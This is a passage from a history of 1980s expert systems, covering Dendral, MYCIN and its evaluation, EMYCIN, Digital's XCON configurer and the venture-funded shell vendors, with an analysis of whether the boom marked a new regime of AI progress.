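# The 1980s expert-systems boom: was it a new regime in AI progress?

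## Expert systems and what would count as a new regime in AI

An expert system is a computer program that does a specialist's task by applying explicit rules, which its builders obtain from human experts. Early examples diagnosed infections, worked out the structure of chemical compounds or advised engineers on how to analyse the stresses in an aircraft wing. University researchers, mainly at Stanford, developed the approach in the late 1960s and the 1970s. From about 1980 to 1987 companies and governments invested heavily in it, and many people came to think that artificial intelligence (AI) had entered a new era. Within a few years much of the industry had failed, and funding and interest fell sharply in what people in the field call an AI winter.

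People who forecast AI still use the 1980s expert-systems boom as evidence. Whether it supports their arguments depends on what the programs could do before the investment came, and on what a lasting change in the pace of AI progress would have looked like.

### From general reasoning to specialist knowledge

Many early AI researchers wanted a single reasoning method that would work on any suitably described problem. The General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, was one attempt. By the mid-1960s the results were thin, and machine translation had become the standard example of a failed forecast. One obstacle, as *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM explains, was that a general-purpose program had far more possible courses of action to search than a computer had the time or memory to examine.

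Dendral, which Stanford researchers began in 1965, addressed a much narrower problem. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, trace it to a conversation between Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who wanted to study how scientists form hypotheses, and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. Lederberg was working on instruments for a NASA mission to Mars, including a mass spectrometer, which breaks a sample's molecules into fragments by bombarding them with electrons and records the fragments' masses. A chemist then has to infer which molecule would break in that way.

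To infer a molecule's structure, Dendral first used an algorithm devised by Lederberg to list, without repeats, every arrangement of a given set of atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow. It then used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break apart to rule out the many arrangements that did not fit the recorded fragments. For instance, single bonds generally break more readily than double ones, and some groups of atoms seldom break apart.

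Later projects copied the way the team gathered the program's knowledge. Lederberg showed an early version of the program to Carl Djerassi, a Stanford authority on mass spectrometry, who saw at once how poor it was. The team asked Djerassi what he knew that the program lacked, and he assigned chemists from his laboratory to supply it. One of them worked almost daily with Bruce Buchanan, who turned the chemist's answers into a form the program could apply. Feigenbaum named this work knowledge engineering. A knowledge engineer interviews experts and turns what they say into rules.

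Feigenbaum concluded from Dendral that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only very secondarily from its method of inference, as he wrote in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). He cited human expertise as support, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. He recalled that in 1967 colleagues would tell him Dendral sounded like good chemistry and then ask what it had to do with AI. Ten years later he could quote other researchers describing a change of paradigm toward his view.

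The evidence was narrower than the claim. Dendral did well while general systems were failing, but Lindsay and colleagues concede that this does not settle which approach is better. Dendral's problem also had a clear measure of success and a tidy notation, and the program's central algorithm, Lederberg's listing algorithm, was mathematical and did not come from interviews with experts.

MYCIN was a harder test, because medicine has no such algorithm. Work on it began at Stanford in 1972 and brought Buchanan together with the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had discovered AI in a computer science course. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe's *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984), the group first wanted a program to monitor hospital prescriptions and warn of unsuitable antibiotics. They realised that such a program would need expert knowledge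 of how to choose antibiotics, so they built one that advised doctors on which drugs to give a patient with a serious infection.

MYCIN's developers first tried storing the medical knowledge as a network of linked facts, modelled on a program that taught geography, but could not see how to keep a long consultation on one line of reasoning. They turned to production rules, which are IF-THEN statements that specify an action to take when certain conditions hold. The doctors could read and criticise these rules, and Shortliffe could quickly show them the results of their latest ones. By the end, MYCIN held about 450 rules and about 1,000 additional facts in tables, and chose among 120 organisms as possible causes of an infection.

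The choice of the first expert system is a matter of taste. In his *Foreword* to the Stanford group's book on MYCIN, Newell calls the program the "granddaddy of expert systems", but adds that the group would probably choose Dendral.

### Rules, facts and the engine that runs them

An expert system of the MYCIN type has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts, and the inference engine is the general program that decides which rules apply and runs them. Conventional programs mix the two. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of a payroll program. It contains knowledge of taxes, but only as steps for producing a payslip, so someone would have to recode it before it could give tax advice.

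A made-up example with three rules shows the engine at work. The task is to diagnose a faulty central-heating system.

1. IF the boiler is running AND the radiators are cold, THEN hot water is not reaching the radiators.
2. IF hot water is not reaching the radiators AND the pump is silent, THEN the pump has failed.
3. IF the pump has failed AND the pump is more than ten years old, THEN replace the pump.

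Suppose a householder has typed in four facts: the boiler is running, the radiators are cold, the pump is silent and the pump is fourteen years old. In forward chaining, the engine works from facts to conclusions. It compares the conditions of all three rules with the stored facts, and only Rule 1 has both conditions met. The engine applies Rule 1 and stores a new fact, that hot water is not reaching the radiators. On the next pass, this fact and the silent pump satisfy Rule 2, so the engine stores the conclusion that the pump has failed. On the third pass, Rule 3 applies and the program prints its advice. A fourth pass adds nothing new, so the engine stops.

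Backward chaining starts with a hypothesis and works back to the facts needed to establish it. Here the engine starts with no facts, only the question of whether to replace the pump. Rule 3 concludes that the pump should be replaced, but first the engine must establish that the pump has failed. Rule 2 concludes that, but depends on whether hot water is reaching the radiators. Rule 1 settles that question, but depends on two facts that no rule supplies, so the program asks the householder whether the boiler is running and whether the radiators are cold. If both answers are yes, Rule 1 applies. The engine then returns to Rule 2 and asks about the pump's noise, and then to Rule 3 and asks the pump's age.

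The logic and the advice are the same either way, but the questions differ. If the householder answers that the radiators are warm, Rule 1 fails. No other rule leads to a failed pump, so the engine drops the hypothesis after two questions and never asks how old the pump is. MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining to avoid needless questions, since a doctor had to type every answer. The chain of rules also gave the program a simple way to explain its reasoning. A doctor who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the rule that needed the answer, and a second WHY brought up the rule above it.

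The heating example has a flaw that real systems shared. A pump may be silent because a fuse has blown, but none of the three rules mentions fuses, so the program recommends a new pump without indicating any uncertainty. A fourth rule would fix that case but not the next one the rules omit. Bobrow and colleagues call MYCIN a shallow system in this sense because it linked symptoms to diseases but had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it.

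Medical rules are seldom certain, so MYCIN's builders attached to each a number they called a certainty factor. It recorded how far the conditions should raise belief in the conclusion. For evidence *e* in favour of a hypothesis *h*, the number was roughly

(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)),

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a doctor thought an organism 20 percent likely before a test and 60 percent likely after it, the factor would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Two rules in favour of the same conclusion, with factors *x* and *y*, combined to *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). The program ignored anything that did not rise above 0.2, which spared the doctor some pointless questions. Two rules of 0.1 each gave 0.19 and so could not put an organism on the list by themselves.

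In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book, Buchanan and Shortliffe admit that their attempt to ground these numbers in probability theory was flawed. They found that the flaw mattered little, since changing a factor from 0.7 to 0.8 did not upset the results, because several rules usually contributed to each conclusion.

### How well MYCIN did, and why doctors never used it

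MYCIN's builders had tested it before, on blood infections, but found the results hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and the specialists disagreed about the right treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979) describes the next test, a comparison in which the judges did not know the source of the advice. It covered meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, for which doctors often have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the cause.

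A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, under rules that guaranteed a mix of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a senior resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a senior medical student. They could consult any book and had no time limit. The treatments the patients had actually received formed a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis judged all hundred prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

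| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable alternative" (of 80) | Cases where five or more of the eight judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
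| Senior resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 52 favourable ratings to the best specialist's 50. The study's statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers differed as a group, and the student's low score accounts for about half of that variation. A fair reading, and the one Buchanan and Shortliffe give, is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists. MYCIN's 65 percent score does not imply a 35 percent error rate. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin alone, as did four of the judges, but the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

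Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the main limitation, which they attributed to the work of rating a hundred prescriptions. A perhaps larger limitation for anyone asking about real work is that MYCIN worked from summaries written by doctors who had already examined the patients and picked out what was relevant. The study tested the choice of drugs, but not whether anybody would use the program on a ward or whether it would help patients.

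Buchanan and Shortliffe had meant from the start to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, the year before the evaluation appeared in print. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons, few of which concern the quality of the advice. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, and the number rose as the knowledge base grew. Few doctors wanted to type anything, and it was easier to telephone a specialist. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but the team had not connected them to MYCIN. The program needed Interlisp, a version of the Lisp programming language, and ran on large machines that hospitals did not have. It covered only a few kinds of infection. Medical agencies wanted a finished product, other funders wanted research, and the team could find no one to fund both.

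Buchanan and Shortliffe once believed that a program that solved an important problem well would come into use on its own, but they later called that belief naive. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds a reason that applies to the whole field. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a program that did it perfectly would save the doctor little work.

### EMYCIN and the price of the next task

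If MYCIN's medical knowledge was separate from its reasoning, it should have been possible to replace the medicine with another subject. In 1974 Bill van Melle, also at Stanford, tried this with the service manual for a 1975 Pontiac. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes the resulting system, which used fifteen rules to diagnose faults in the car's horn circuit. The system was tiny, but it worked, and the exercise exposed a few places where the engine relied on medical assumptions.

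The general version of MYCIN was called EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN". It was an early shell, an inference engine supplied without rules so that others could add their own. By the time van Melle (1979) presented *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs*, developers had used it in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

Three of these systems give an idea of how much work a new task took. PUFF interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. According to Feigenbaum, it had 55 rules, drawn from a hundred cases in less than 50 hours of work with the hospital's expert. On 150 further cases it agreed with expert diagnoses between about 90 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly one counted a match. SACON advised engineers on how to set up a complicated program for structural analysis. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience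 Using EMYCIN*, estimated that its 170 rules took about four hours each, or roughly four person-months in all, half of them the expert's. CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, took three days and about an hour a rule for some 60 rules. However, its expert was a third-year medical student, and no established specialist had yet refined the knowledge the student supplied, so the lower figure is for a prototype.

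These were short times compared with the years a team had spent on MYCIN, but the time was saved by reusing the engine. Builders still had to interview experts, write rules and correct mistakes for each new subject, and they already regarded that work as the bottleneck. Experts found it hard to say what they knew. Bennett and Engelmore made their best progress on SACON when the knowledge engineer pretended to be EMYCIN and asked the expert, step by step, for whatever rule the engine would need next.

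The EMYCIN engine suited problems such as diagnosis, in which the user describes a situation once and the answer comes from a list fixed in advance. It worked poorly for planning or construction, and for monitoring, where new data keep arriving. Buchanan and Shortliffe called its generality "strongly bounded".

### Six signs of a regime

A regime here means a period in which AI advances by a stable process, so that past progress within it helps predict the next few years. If expert systems had started one in about 1980, an observer in 1984 could have measured the gains of the previous four years and projected the next four with some confidence. Otherwise, each success was a separate piece of work, and even a long list of them would have given that observer little basis for predicting further progress.

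Six regime indicators help tell the two situations apart. The checklist is this reference's own, and someone else could reasonably draw up a different one.

- Measured performance: programs reach expert level on real work, and somebody has tested them at it.
- Investment: money, firms, people and governments arrive quickly.
- Scaling: performance rises predictably as developers add more of an input that money can buy. For expert systems the natural candidate was rules, and so the hours of the people who wrote them.
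- Generality: developers can carry one method to new tasks at little extra cost.
- Falling cost: a given level of performance becomes steadily cheaper to obtain.
- Self-funding: what users pay covers the next round of development.

Measured performance and investment can appear without the other four. A team with a good expert and enough patience can bring a program up to specialist level in one narrow field without learning how much work the next field would take or how much doubling the number of rules would improve performance. Investors act on expectations, and may commit money well before anyone knows whether customers will keep paying.

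At the end of the 1970s, expert systems had a fair claim to measured performance on real work, if ten cases on paper count as real work. The evidence on generality was mixed, since EMYCIN made the inference engine reusable but left most of the labour of building a system. Nobody could judge whether expert systems were self-funding until companies relied on them every day, as Digital Equipment Corporation soon did with XCON, the first large commercial success.

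## XCON, the first large commercial success (1978–1986)

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, while most other manufacturers sold a few standard systems with limited options. A buyer of Digital's VAX-11/780 could pick from about 400 components, including disk drives, memory units, cabinets and cables. A typical system contained about 90 of them, and almost every order was different. Before a factory could build the machine, somebody had to configure it, which meant checking that the chosen parts would work together, identifying any missing parts and deciding where each part should go.

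Technical editors in Digital's assembly plants configured each system by checking the order and drawing the diagrams that technicians used to assemble it. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, writes in *R1 And Beyond*, an account of how AI came to the company, that this step had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed. John McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the program that finally succeeded, blamed conventional programming tools. A configuration took about a thousand steps, with three possible continuations at a typical step. The experts could also identify what knowledge a program lacked only after seeing its mistakes, so nobody could have written a full specification in advance.

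McDermott's technical report on the program, *R1* (1980), includes a sample order that shows what could go wrong. The customer had ordered ten disk drives of one type but only one controller, which could handle eight. The program connected eight drives, set two aside and noted that the customer might have forgotten a second controller. It also added five small parts that the system needed to work.

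Sam Fuller, who left Carnegie Mellon University for Digital in 1978, connected the company with AI research. He suspected that a program built on expert knowledge might succeed where the others had failed. That December, McDermott and a colleague from Carnegie Mellon spent half a day hearing about the problem and offered to solve it. The manager in charge wanted to believe them but was not convinced enough to pay, so they agreed to build a small demonstration first. McDermott called his program R1, after a joke that begins "Four years ago I couldn't even say 'knowledge engineer', now I ..." and ends "are one". Digital's staff called it XCON.

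### What XCON stored and how it ran

XCON kept its information in three places. A database described each component the VAX supported (420 by 1980) using about eight properties, such as voltage, size and the type of cable it needed. Production rules specified how components could go together. Working memory held the parts the customer had chosen for the current order, the parts the program had already placed and the results of calculations such as the length of a cable run. It started empty for each order and held about 500 items during an average run.

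McDermott wrote the rules in OPS, a language that Carnegie Mellon researchers had developed with money from the Pentagon's research agency. OPS supplies the inference engine, so the programmer writes only the rules. The engine works by forward chaining, as in the first run of the heating example. On each cycle it matches all the rules against working memory and carries out one whose conditions hold. An average order took 1,056 cycles, at about 150 milliseconds each.

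Comparing several hundred rules with several hundred facts a thousand times could have been very slow. Charles Forgy, the main designer of OPS, avoided this with an algorithm that records which conditions already hold and rechecks only those affected by the last action. The time per cycle therefore barely increased as McDermott added rules.

Often several rules applied at once. In many cases it made no difference which one OPS picked, for instance when two identical cables were available. Where it did matter, XCON relied on OPS to pick the more specific rule. For example, one rule puts a power supply into a cabinet next to the unit that needs it. A second rule has the same conditions plus two more, that the unit is of a particular type and that a certain voltage regulator is available, and it installs the regulator along with the power supply. When both rules apply, OPS picks the second.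 McDermott could therefore add an exception as a new rule without changing the ordinary one.

He also divided the work into ordered subtasks. A marker in working memory named the current subtask, and nearly every rule had a condition that tied it to one marker. A subtask had about eight rules on average, so only a handful of XCON's 772 rules could run at any moment. When none of them applied, a default rule closed the subtask. In the version of April 1980, the top level had six stages, and the one for the Unibus had the most rules. The Unibus was a shared set of wires that linked the processor to devices such as printers, terminals and some disk drives. The six stages had the following numbers of rules.

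| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| Check the order for mismatched or missing parts and correct it | 196 |
| Fill the cabinets that hold the processor | 87 |
| Fit the circuit boards for Unibus devices into boxes, and the boxes into cabinets | 256 |
| Assign the panels that the devices' cables plug into | 30 |
| Lay the system out on the floor | 61 |
| Choose the cables | 36 |

Another 106 rules printed the result. By McDermott's count, only 480 of the 772 rules contained knowledge about configuring computers. The others did housekeeping, such as counting parts or closing subtasks.

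### Why it needed almost no search

Judged by the number of possible sequences of steps, configuration looks as infeasible to search as the problems that had overwhelmed the early general-purpose programs. An average run takes roughly 800 steps before printing, and with three possible continuations at each step, the number of possible sequences would have more than 380 digits.

At nearly every step, XCON's rules contained enough information to pick an action that would be part of an acceptable configuration, so the program did not explore alternatives and never had to undo an action. McDermott called this method Match and said it requires that the information needed for a decision be available when the decision comes up, and that the decision affect only matters that are still open. XCON's division into subtasks met both requirements. For example, XCON assigned boxes to cabinets before filling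 the boxes, because the length of the Unibus depends on where the boxes are, and the rules for filling a box depend on that length.

Unlike XCON, novices at the job often made decisions in the wrong order and had to go back, and experienced editors sometimes did too.

The Unibus was the exception because placing its circuit boards was a packing problem, and no known method solves such problems without some trial and error. The boards had an ideal sequence, set by how urgently and how fast each device needed to send data, but they also had to fit into a limited number of slots without drawing too much power. XCON first tried the ideal sequence. If the boards did not fit, it tried small departures from that sequence, then larger ones, and finally added another box. The first attempt worked on 18 of 20 sample orders. The other two needed three attempts each, and a failed attempt took 281 cycles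 on average.

McDermott published an English version of one rule from this stage in a shorter conference paper, also called *R1* (1980). It concerns a multiplexer, a circuit board that lets several terminals share one connection to the computer. The board sits in a backplane, a frame of slots inside a box, but the terminals' cables plug into a panel elsewhere in the same cabinet. In plainer words, the rule is:

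IF

- the program is placing Unibus boards in a box,
- it has chosen the next board to place,
- that board is a terminal multiplexer,
- the program has not yet reserved any panel space for it,
- working memory contains the number and type of slots the board needs,
- a backplane of the right type has that many slots free, and
- working memory contains the electrical load on that backplane and its position in the box,

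THEN start the subtask of checking that there is panel space for a multiplexer.

The rule covers one exception to ordinary board placement, in which a multiplexer fits its slots but is useless because its cables have nowhere to connect. Once XCON has reserved a panel, the fourth condition becomes false, so the rule stops applying and an ordinary rule can put the board in its slots. If the cabinet has no panel space left, the program must try a different board or use another cabinet.

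Most of XCON's rules were about this narrow. Its configuration rules averaged between seven and eight conditions, two of which only identified the subtask.

### From 250 rules to 750

McDermott learned the basics from two configuration manuals and from Dick Caruso, a Digital engineer who had already broken the job down into subtasks. The prototype had about 250 rules and took about three person-months, or roughly two hours a rule, half of what Bennett and Engelmore reported for their structural-analysis adviser SACON. In April 1979 McDermott showed it to about 60 people at Digital. It configured simple orders correctly but made many mistakes on complicated ones. Nobody was convinced that it could be made to handle the hard cases, but the company agreed to pay for more work.

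McDermott guessed from the mistakes that the program had about half the knowledge it needed, and suggested four or five months would be enough. This became a commitment to deliver, by the end of September, a program that configured at least 75 percent of its orders correctly and that people could easily correct when it failed. He delivered it a day and a half early.

McDermott ran orders through XCON and showed the results to experts. In his first interviews he had pressed them for exceptions, and they had assured him that they had told him everything. When they saw the program's mistakes, they asked how it could have made them. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once somebody mentioned it. McDermott then found the rule responsible, which was easy because the mistake showed which subtask was involved, and either changed it or split it into two rules, one for each situation. One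 conversation often brought out several other rules the expert associated with the same situation.

By the end of September XCON had about 750 rules, three times as many as in April. McDermott remarked that the program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. The ratio is rough, because some of the 500 new rules covered types of component that the prototype could not handle at all, and because the program had more rules than it needed. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote it the next year in a new version of OPS, they cut it to about 500 rules while adding a few abilities. About 150 of the rules they removed had been redundant or needlessly specific.

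The 20 sample orders that he analysed support the general point better. About a third of the rules ran on every order, another third ran on none, and the rest ran on only some. A builder who had seen only those 20 orders would have had no reason to write the third that never ran. This also explains why his estimate was so far off. A program that handles simple cases gives little idea of how many unusual ones are still to come, a problem that other builders of expert systems would meet on larger projects.

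### The 1979 validation and the first year of use

In October and November 1979 Digital tested whether XCON could replace its human configurers. Six experts examined the program's output for the 50 most recent orders, ten orders at a time. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human configurers normally dealt with. After each group, McDermott corrected the rules and a Digital engineer corrected the database, and XCON reran the faulty orders along with the next group.

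The experts were very impressed. They thought XCON would probably do better than people, who have lapses of attention, and recommended using it in at least one plant as soon as possible. If the 12 mistakes fell on 12 different orders, the program had got 76 percent of the orders completely right, just over the target. McDermott had reached this point in less than a year of work.

The program changed during the test, so the 50 orders do not measure any single version of it. The experts knew they were checking a program, and no technical editor configured the same orders for comparison. MYCIN's blind comparison with specialists was better in both respects. But Digital's 50 orders were real, not cases picked and summarised for the test, and the company was about to build machines from the answers.

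XCON went into regular use in January 1980. At first a former technical editor checked every diagram before the technicians received it. By April XCON had configured more than 300 further orders, and experts had found nine of the results, about 3 percent, unacceptable.

Then the results got worse. From May to December 1980, the plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of the orders. Digital's staff sorted the reports into five groups of about equal size: a wrong entry in the component database, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an order entered incorrectly, and a misunderstanding by the person who complained. Only the first three were XCON's fault, so it made mistakes on roughly a quarter of the orders. Many people at Digital had expected it to get at least 90 percent right by then.

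McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Conditions had also become harder, since the average order had grown more complex by June, use had spread to all of Digital's American assembly plants, and in October two Digital employees extended the program to a second VAX model. The standard may have changed as well, because the experts had judged whether a configuration was acceptable, while a plant could report anything it thought incorrect. The 3 percent and the 40 percent therefore don't measure the same thing, and any account of XCON's accuracy should mention both.

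One complaint, unrelated to accuracy, concerned incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of those that reached the plants. XCON added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. However, a plant would assemble what it could while somebody asked the customer about the rest, so the technicians had no use for a diagram full of parts that nobody had ordered. McDermott and two Digital employees changed the program to configure such orders a second time without the parts that depended on missing ones, which took less than a person-month and about 50 rules. The program also gained other abilities, such as planning the layout of the customer's room, and by December the rewritten version had grown from 500 rules to about 850.

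Digital also wanted XCON to run faster. After the company moved it to one of its own VAX machines, XCON took about 15 minutes of processor time per order, and Digital wanted less than two. OPS was written in Lisp, so Forgy and Digital began rewriting OPS in a faster language. Early trials suggested that an order would then take about a minute and a half.

Digital also had to build a group to look after the program. The group had 12 people by the end of 1980, and those who were to maintain the rules each took about three months to become proficient in OPS. Carnegie Mellon handed all further development over to Digital in January 1981. By the mid-1980s, according to Polit, XCON had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 that Digital made in the United States. Wright (1993) cites a Digital estimate that 40 to 50 percent of its product knowledge changed every year.

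### How much money it saved

The best-known claim about XCON is that it saved Digital $25 million a year, but it is unclear who first estimated this figure. Neither McDermott's 1981 history nor Polit's article includes such a figure, though both men had good reason to mention one. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a magazine article from the late 1980s, states the $25 million as fact without saying who estimated it or what it includes. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of undated lecture notes, says XCON "was reckoned to be saving" that amount, also without saying who estimated it.

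The Time article is unreliable on XCON. It describes XCON as a system to help salesmen choose parts from tens of thousands of alternatives. That is closer to XSEL, a separate program that McDermott's group designed to help salespeople choose components and pass the order on to XCON. The article also dates XCON's entry into service to 1981, a year too late.

The Middlesex notes put the total at 80,000 orders by 1986, an average of about 12,000 a year since 1980, so a saving of $25 million a year would come to about $2,000 an order. The number of orders probably rose over time, so the saving on each would have been lower by the late 1980s, perhaps $1,000. That still seems too much to come from the technical editors' time alone, unless a configuration took them days. Most of the money would have to come from mistakes that Digital avoided, fewer parts shipped late, or quicker deliveries. These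 savings may well have been large, but their size depends on a guess about what would have happened without XCON.

The program's cost matters much less. Even at $100,000 a person, a generous estimate for 1980, the first maintenance group of 12 would have cost $1.2 million a year.

A larger figure, of more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system combined, also circulates, and its origin is no clearer. By 1989, when members of Digital's team looked back on a decade of this work in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, the company had a set of configuration programs, so a combined total would not show what XCON contributed. XCON probably paid for itself, since Digital kept expanding it for years. The precise sums deserve little weight, though vendors would soon cite XCON to customers as proof that the technology paid off.

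### A task of the right size

McDermott thought he had been lucky in his problem. He and Digital almost started with the PDP-11, an older line of computers whose configuration caused the company bigger and more serious difficulties. The two tasks are the same in the abstract, but the PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and its rules about what could go with what were less specific, so a program would have needed many more of them. He believed that if they had started there, Digital would probably never have accepted XCON. The VAX task was "a perfect size" because it needed enough knowledge to be interesting but did not push hard on what knowledge engineers could do at the time. Anyone who looked could see steady progress, which mattered because most people at the company were cautious about the project and a few determined opponents could have ended it.

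Other features of the task also helped. The experts could describe its subtasks and their order, even though they could not list the exceptions. About 50 properties were enough to describe every component. The facts were definite, such as whether a cabinet had room for a board, so XCON did not need anything like MYCIN's certainty factors. Mistakes were easy to find, because a person checked the early diagrams and a technician then tried to build the machine. By contrast, a doctor who acts on a wrong diagnosis may not discover the error for days, and may never find out which rule caused it.

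Few tasks combine all of this, and companies that modeled their projects on XCON often could not tell beforehand whether theirs did. McDermott himself knew this about his own task only in retrospect. In April 1979 he thought the program was half finished, and he realized only later how badly starting with the PDP-11 might have gone.

### XCON as evidence of measured performance

The evidence for XCON's performance is stronger than for any earlier expert system. Digital tested it on real orders, put it to work, and kept records of what went wrong. No earlier system in this report had been through a comparable period of daily use in which people who hadn't built it reported its faults.

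The claim that it outperformed people is weaker, since it rests on the impression of six experts rather than a comparison. The Middlesex notes give an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent by 1986, but do not explain how it was measured. If the figure is right, XCON had improved a great deal since 1980, through years of corrections by a dedicated staff. This fits what McDermott had told Digital to expect. He compared the program to an apprentice and warned that it would keep making occasional mistakes even as an expert. In 1981 he was less sure that Digital, or any large corporation, was ready to give real responsibility to a program that would make mistakes.

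## Vendors, investors and corporate AI departments (1980–1986)

A university partner supplied Digital with both XCON's designer and its inference engine. Most companies had to buy their tools and advice, and researchers soon began leaving universities to sell both. By the mid-1980s four American firms, known in the industry as the Gang of Four, led the trade: Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and the Carnegie Group. In an MIT thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) reconstructed their history and finances from press reports and more than twenty interviews.

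### What the four firms sold

Teknowledge, founded in 1981 by twenty people, many of them Stanford researchers, began by selling training. Denny Brown, who joined the next year, described the courses in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of industry veterans. Executives could take a one-day briefing, and their staff a one-week overview, a five-week course or a six-month programme that at its fullest had 24 people from around the world. Teknowledge then developed EMYCIN, the general version of MYCIN, into S.1, a commercial shell for workstations. A simpler shell, M.1, ran on personal computers and cost about $12,000. The two were incompatible, so a customer who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite the knowledge base. Salespeople demonstrated M.1 with a program that chose a wine to suit a meal, which did little to impress corporate buyers.

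Feigenbaum, a founder of Teknowledge, had already started IntelliCorp with three colleagues in 1980. At first it was called IntelliGenetics and sold software to molecular biologists. At the end of 1983 it released KEE, the Knowledge Engineering Environment, a $60,000 shell that ran on Lisp machines, workstations designed for the Lisp programming language. Peter Friedland, another IntelliCorp founder, told the Computer History Museum meeting that the prospectus for the company's first share sale, in 1983, was almost entirely about biology, while the one for its second, two years later, was almost entirely about expert systems. Revenue rose from a little over $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985.

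Inference, near Los Angeles, had weaker ties to the universities. Chuck Williams and Alex Jacobson founded it in 1979 and introduced its shell, ART (the Automated Reasoning Tool), in 1984. ART also ran on Lisp machines and competed directly with KEE. Its special feature was hypothetical reasoning, which let a program work out what would follow from an assumption.

The Carnegie Group owed its existence to a customer, Digital. Mark Fox recalled that he, McDermott and two other Carnegie Mellon researchers were toying with the idea of starting a company when Digital offered them a million or two dollars of contracts, plus a million in equipment in exchange for shares. They had no business plan until Digital required one before signing. The company developed a shell, Knowledge Craft, but custom projects still brought in 90 percent of its revenue in 1986.

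Phillips gives the following totals for the money each firm had raised by 1986.

| Company | Founded | Main shells | Funding by 1986 | Main shareholders among large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | 1981 | S.1, M.1 | $17 million | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, NYNEX, FMC |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | KEE | $29 million | Mostly public shareholders |
| Inference | 1979 | ART | $15 million | Ford, Lockheed |
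| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Knowledge Craft | $11 million | Digital, Texas Instruments, Ford, Boeing |

### Customers who were also shareholders

General Motors bought 11 percent of Teknowledge in 1984 for $3 million and later raised its investment to $4.1 million. Lockheed took a minority stake in Inference the same year and had put in $6 million by 1986. Ford, which wanted to use the software itself, backed two of the four. It paid $6.5 million for its share of the Carnegie Group, and in 1985 it committed about $14 million to Inference through shares, development contracts and technology-transfer agreements. In return, Inference was to build Ford several expert systems, including one to approve credit and another to help design and diagnose brakes. Texas Instruments, a computer maker that wanted to sell the software, put $5 million into the Carnegie Group and, according to Fox, guaranteed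 it another $2 million to $3 million of projects.

Fox recalled that raising money was easy. He was giving talks on AI at Ford, Boeing and Texas Instruments, and when he mentioned over lunch that Digital had invested in his new company, his hosts asked whether they could invest too.

These arrangements make the vendors' early sales hard to interpret. A sale is ordinarily evidence that the buyer thinks the product is worth its price, but a buyer that owns part of the seller has another reason to pay. Several of these buyers were also paying to find out how useful AI might be. Fox said that many clients wanted a project for this purpose and had no particular problem to solve.

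Stock-market investors had less contact with the technology and paid high prices for shares. IntelliCorp had never reported a profit when it raised about $22 million in its second share sale, in 1985. Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualised earnings. Friedland estimated that nearly 10,000 people came to the main international AI conference in 1985, about 8,500 of them for the trade show.

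Not every company needed outside capital. Advanced Decision Systems, a smaller company, started in 1979 with $10,000 from each of its five founders and raised no other equity before they sold it in 1991. Much of its income came from research and prototype contracts with the Pentagon and other federal agencies, and its revenue peaked at a little over $20 million a year. Its founders had never meant to go public, so they could rely on contract income.

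### The cost that a shell left to the buyer

A shell contained no knowledge of the buyer's business. Phillips writes that vendors at first expected a customer's computing department to install the software after a little training, much as it would install a database. But some of the best programmers in American universities had designed the shells for people like themselves, and most departments could do little with the software without help.

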